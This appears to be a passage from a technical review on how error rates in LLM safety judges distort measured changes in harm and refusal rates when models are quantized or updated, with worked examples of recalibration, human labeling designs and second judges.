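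Reusing an older version's calibration made 59 of the 60 coding comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. These judges were poor at separating working fixes from failed ones. Their true positive rate minus their false positive rate was typically between 0.19 and 0.38, so dividing by this difference multiplied errors by roughly three to five. Errors would grow much less with a judge whose difference was 0.88.

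### Evidence from compressed models

A new version of an agent often uses a different underlying model, so its outputs probably differ more from the old version's than a compressed copy's do from the original's. Li's figures therefore show what can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how large the error is after compression. The most direct evidence comes from Kaya, who measured the effect of 4-bit quantization with two judges and with human labels. These are the changes in the rate of harmful replies in the forced start, in percentage points:

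| Source of the labels | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main judge | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +11.0 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Kaya's own labels | +19.4 | +0.7 | −4.0 |

All three sources identify Qwen2.5-3B as the model that became more harmful, but the human estimate is three times the main judge's. A developer with a margin of 10 points might have accepted this copy based on the main judge but rejected it based on the human labels.

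Part of the gap may arise because the judge's error rate differs between the two models. Kaya's figures imply that, based on human labels, the harm rate was about 29 percent for the original and 48 percent for the 4-bit build. The judge's rates were 18.0 and 24.2 percent. If 89 percent of the judge's flags were correct for each model, it caught about 56 percent of the original's harmful replies and 45 percent of the 4-bit build's.

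Ordinary shrinkage from judge errors could also explain much of the gap. A judge that caught 49 percent of harms in both models and wrongly flagged 4 percent of harmless replies would measure a true rise of 14 points as about 6. The 95 percent interval around the human estimate runs from 6.0 to 33.4 points, so a true rise of 14 is quite possible. The data suggest, but do not establish, that the judge missed a larger share of the copy's harms. Kaya's main judge was itself a 4-bit model from the same family as Qwen2.5-3B, which is another reason for an independent check.

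The measured effect of compression in Ferrara's stereotype test also depends on the judge. Between the least and most compressed builds, the stereotype rate rose by 3.6 points according to the judge from the builds' own model family and by 2.8 points according to the independent one. But the first rate nearly doubled, from 4.2 to 7.8 percent, while the second grew by only about an eighth, so a limit on the ratio between the two builds' rates would give different results with different judges. The first judge had matched about 94 percent of the labels on a set of reference responses, but this did not indicate how few stereotypes it would find in the models' actual answers.

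A judge can also make a compressed copy look less safe than it is, if it raises more false alarms on the copy than on the original. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, people checked 500 of a judge's verdicts. All 43 false alarms were clear refusals followed by harmless explanation, such as why the request was dangerous. Kadadekar found that compressed models that refused less often than the original tended to write longer refusals when they did refuse. If the extra text is also harmless explanation, a judge like the one in *SARSteer* could raise more false alarms on the copy.

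According to *SARSteer*, its judge errs only by marking safe answers as harmful, so the measured harm rates are upper bounds. These rates are cautious estimates for a single model, but the difference between a compressed model's rate and the original's is not necessarily cautious. If the compressed model writes shorter refusals, it would trigger fewer false alarms, which could hide a real increase in harm.

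### Human labels where they matter most

The safest remedy is to have people label responses from both models. To limit the work, Kaya used the judge to choose which pairs of replies to label. For Qwen2.5-3B, the 562 prompts fell into three groups:

| Judge's verdicts on the two replies | Prompts | Pairs labeled | Prompts that each labeled pair represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful, one not | 101 | 101 | 1 |
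| Both harmful | 68 | 25 | 2.7 |
| Neither harmful | 393 | 25 | 15.7 |

Labeling all the pairs with different verdicts corrects the judge's mistakes on those pairs. In 34 of them only the 4-bit build's reply was harmful, and in 9 only the original's was. The net increase of 25 harmful replies is 4.4 percent of the 562 prompts. The other 15 percentage points of the human estimate come from the 50 pairs sampled from the remaining groups.

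A tester who labeled only the pairs with different verdicts would therefore have missed most of the estimated increase. If the judge misses a harmful reply from the copy and the original's reply is harmless, it classifies both as harmless and the pair ends up in the last group. But 25 labeled pairs are too few for a group of 393. Each one in which only the copy's reply is harmful adds 2.8 points to the estimate, which is the main reason for the wide interval. Kaya had planned to label 100 more pairs with matching verdicts if the judge agreed poorly with the human labels, but did not.

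The design still requires a lot of manual labeling. Kaya labeled 800 replies for three small models and, as the only annotator, could not measure disagreement between people. Kaya saw each pair of replies side by side, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which, but gave each reply its own label. This makes the replies easier to compare while keeping the classes of a pointwise judge.

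Li recommends labeling both versions' outputs on a random sample of tasks. The tester takes the difference the judge finds between the versions over all tasks and corrects it by the judge's average error on the labeled sample. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Because the sample is random, the correction is right on average, whatever mistakes the judge makes. A tuned form of the method gives less weight to a poor judge.

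The judge saves little labeling in such comparisons. With labels for 80 coding tasks, the typical 95 percent interval was 14.2 points wide with the judge and 14.9 points without it. Choosing more tasks on which the judge's verdicts differed gave a wider interval, 15.0 points. If two versions' true outcomes differ on 25 percent of tasks, Li's formula gives a requirement of about 780 labeled pairs without a judge, or 610 with a fairly informative one, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference on future tasks.

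### Fresh calibration and second judges

Another option is to measure the judge's error rates on the copy's own responses. In the example with differential error, the correct rates for the copy are a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.02, which give

(10.12 − 2) / 0.58 = 14 percent

Estimating the true rate of harmful responses requires labeling some responses that the judge did not flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labels only the flagged ones, which shows how many flags are false but not how many harmful responses the judge missed.

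Fresh calibration takes many labels when harm is uncommon. If 14 percent of the copy's responses are harmful, people have to label about 700 random responses to find 100 harmful ones. The errors in the estimated TPR and FPR would then give the corrected harm rate a standard error of at least 1.4 percentage points. With a judge this weak, the tester might as well use the human labels directly, because counting the harmful responses among the same 700 would give a standard error of 1.3 points.

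Adding a second judge takes only one more model run per response. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 items that a smaller judge had assessed. The two judges agreed on 89.9 percent of the items, and all ten builds that Kadadekar had flagged for lost refusals were still flagged under the new judge. This supports the finding that those builds lost refusals, since most of the losses were well over 10 points. It would be much weaker support for a claim about a 2-point margin. Neither judge's labels were checked against human labels.

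The choice of judge can affect whether a model meets a limit on its compliance rate when the model is close to that limit. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared its main judge with three others, which agreed with the main judge on 85 to 91 percent of compliance labels. The method under test had a compliance rate between 1.96 and 2.82 percent, depending on the judge. It would meet a 3 percent limit with all four judges, but a 2.5 percent limit with only some of them.

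Judges can agree and still be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were nearly unanimous about some types of request but disagreed with the human labels. Three of the four judges were each right on only 17 to 30 percent of the responses that the other three all misjudged. Combining judges helps somewhat. In the clinical study, the best single judge scored 0.81 at telling faulty cases from correct ones, and six judges together scored about 0.85. In Li's coding comparisons, averaging three judges' probabilities reduced the average error from 3.8 to 3.0 points, but differential error remained.

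Li points out that rechecking a judge on an old set of labeled responses can show that the judge has changed, but not that it makes new mistakes on a new model's outputs. A tester with a limited budget can run two judges from different model families on every response and have people label the cases where they disagree. People also need to label a random sample of the cases where the judges agree, because these include any harms that both judges miss.
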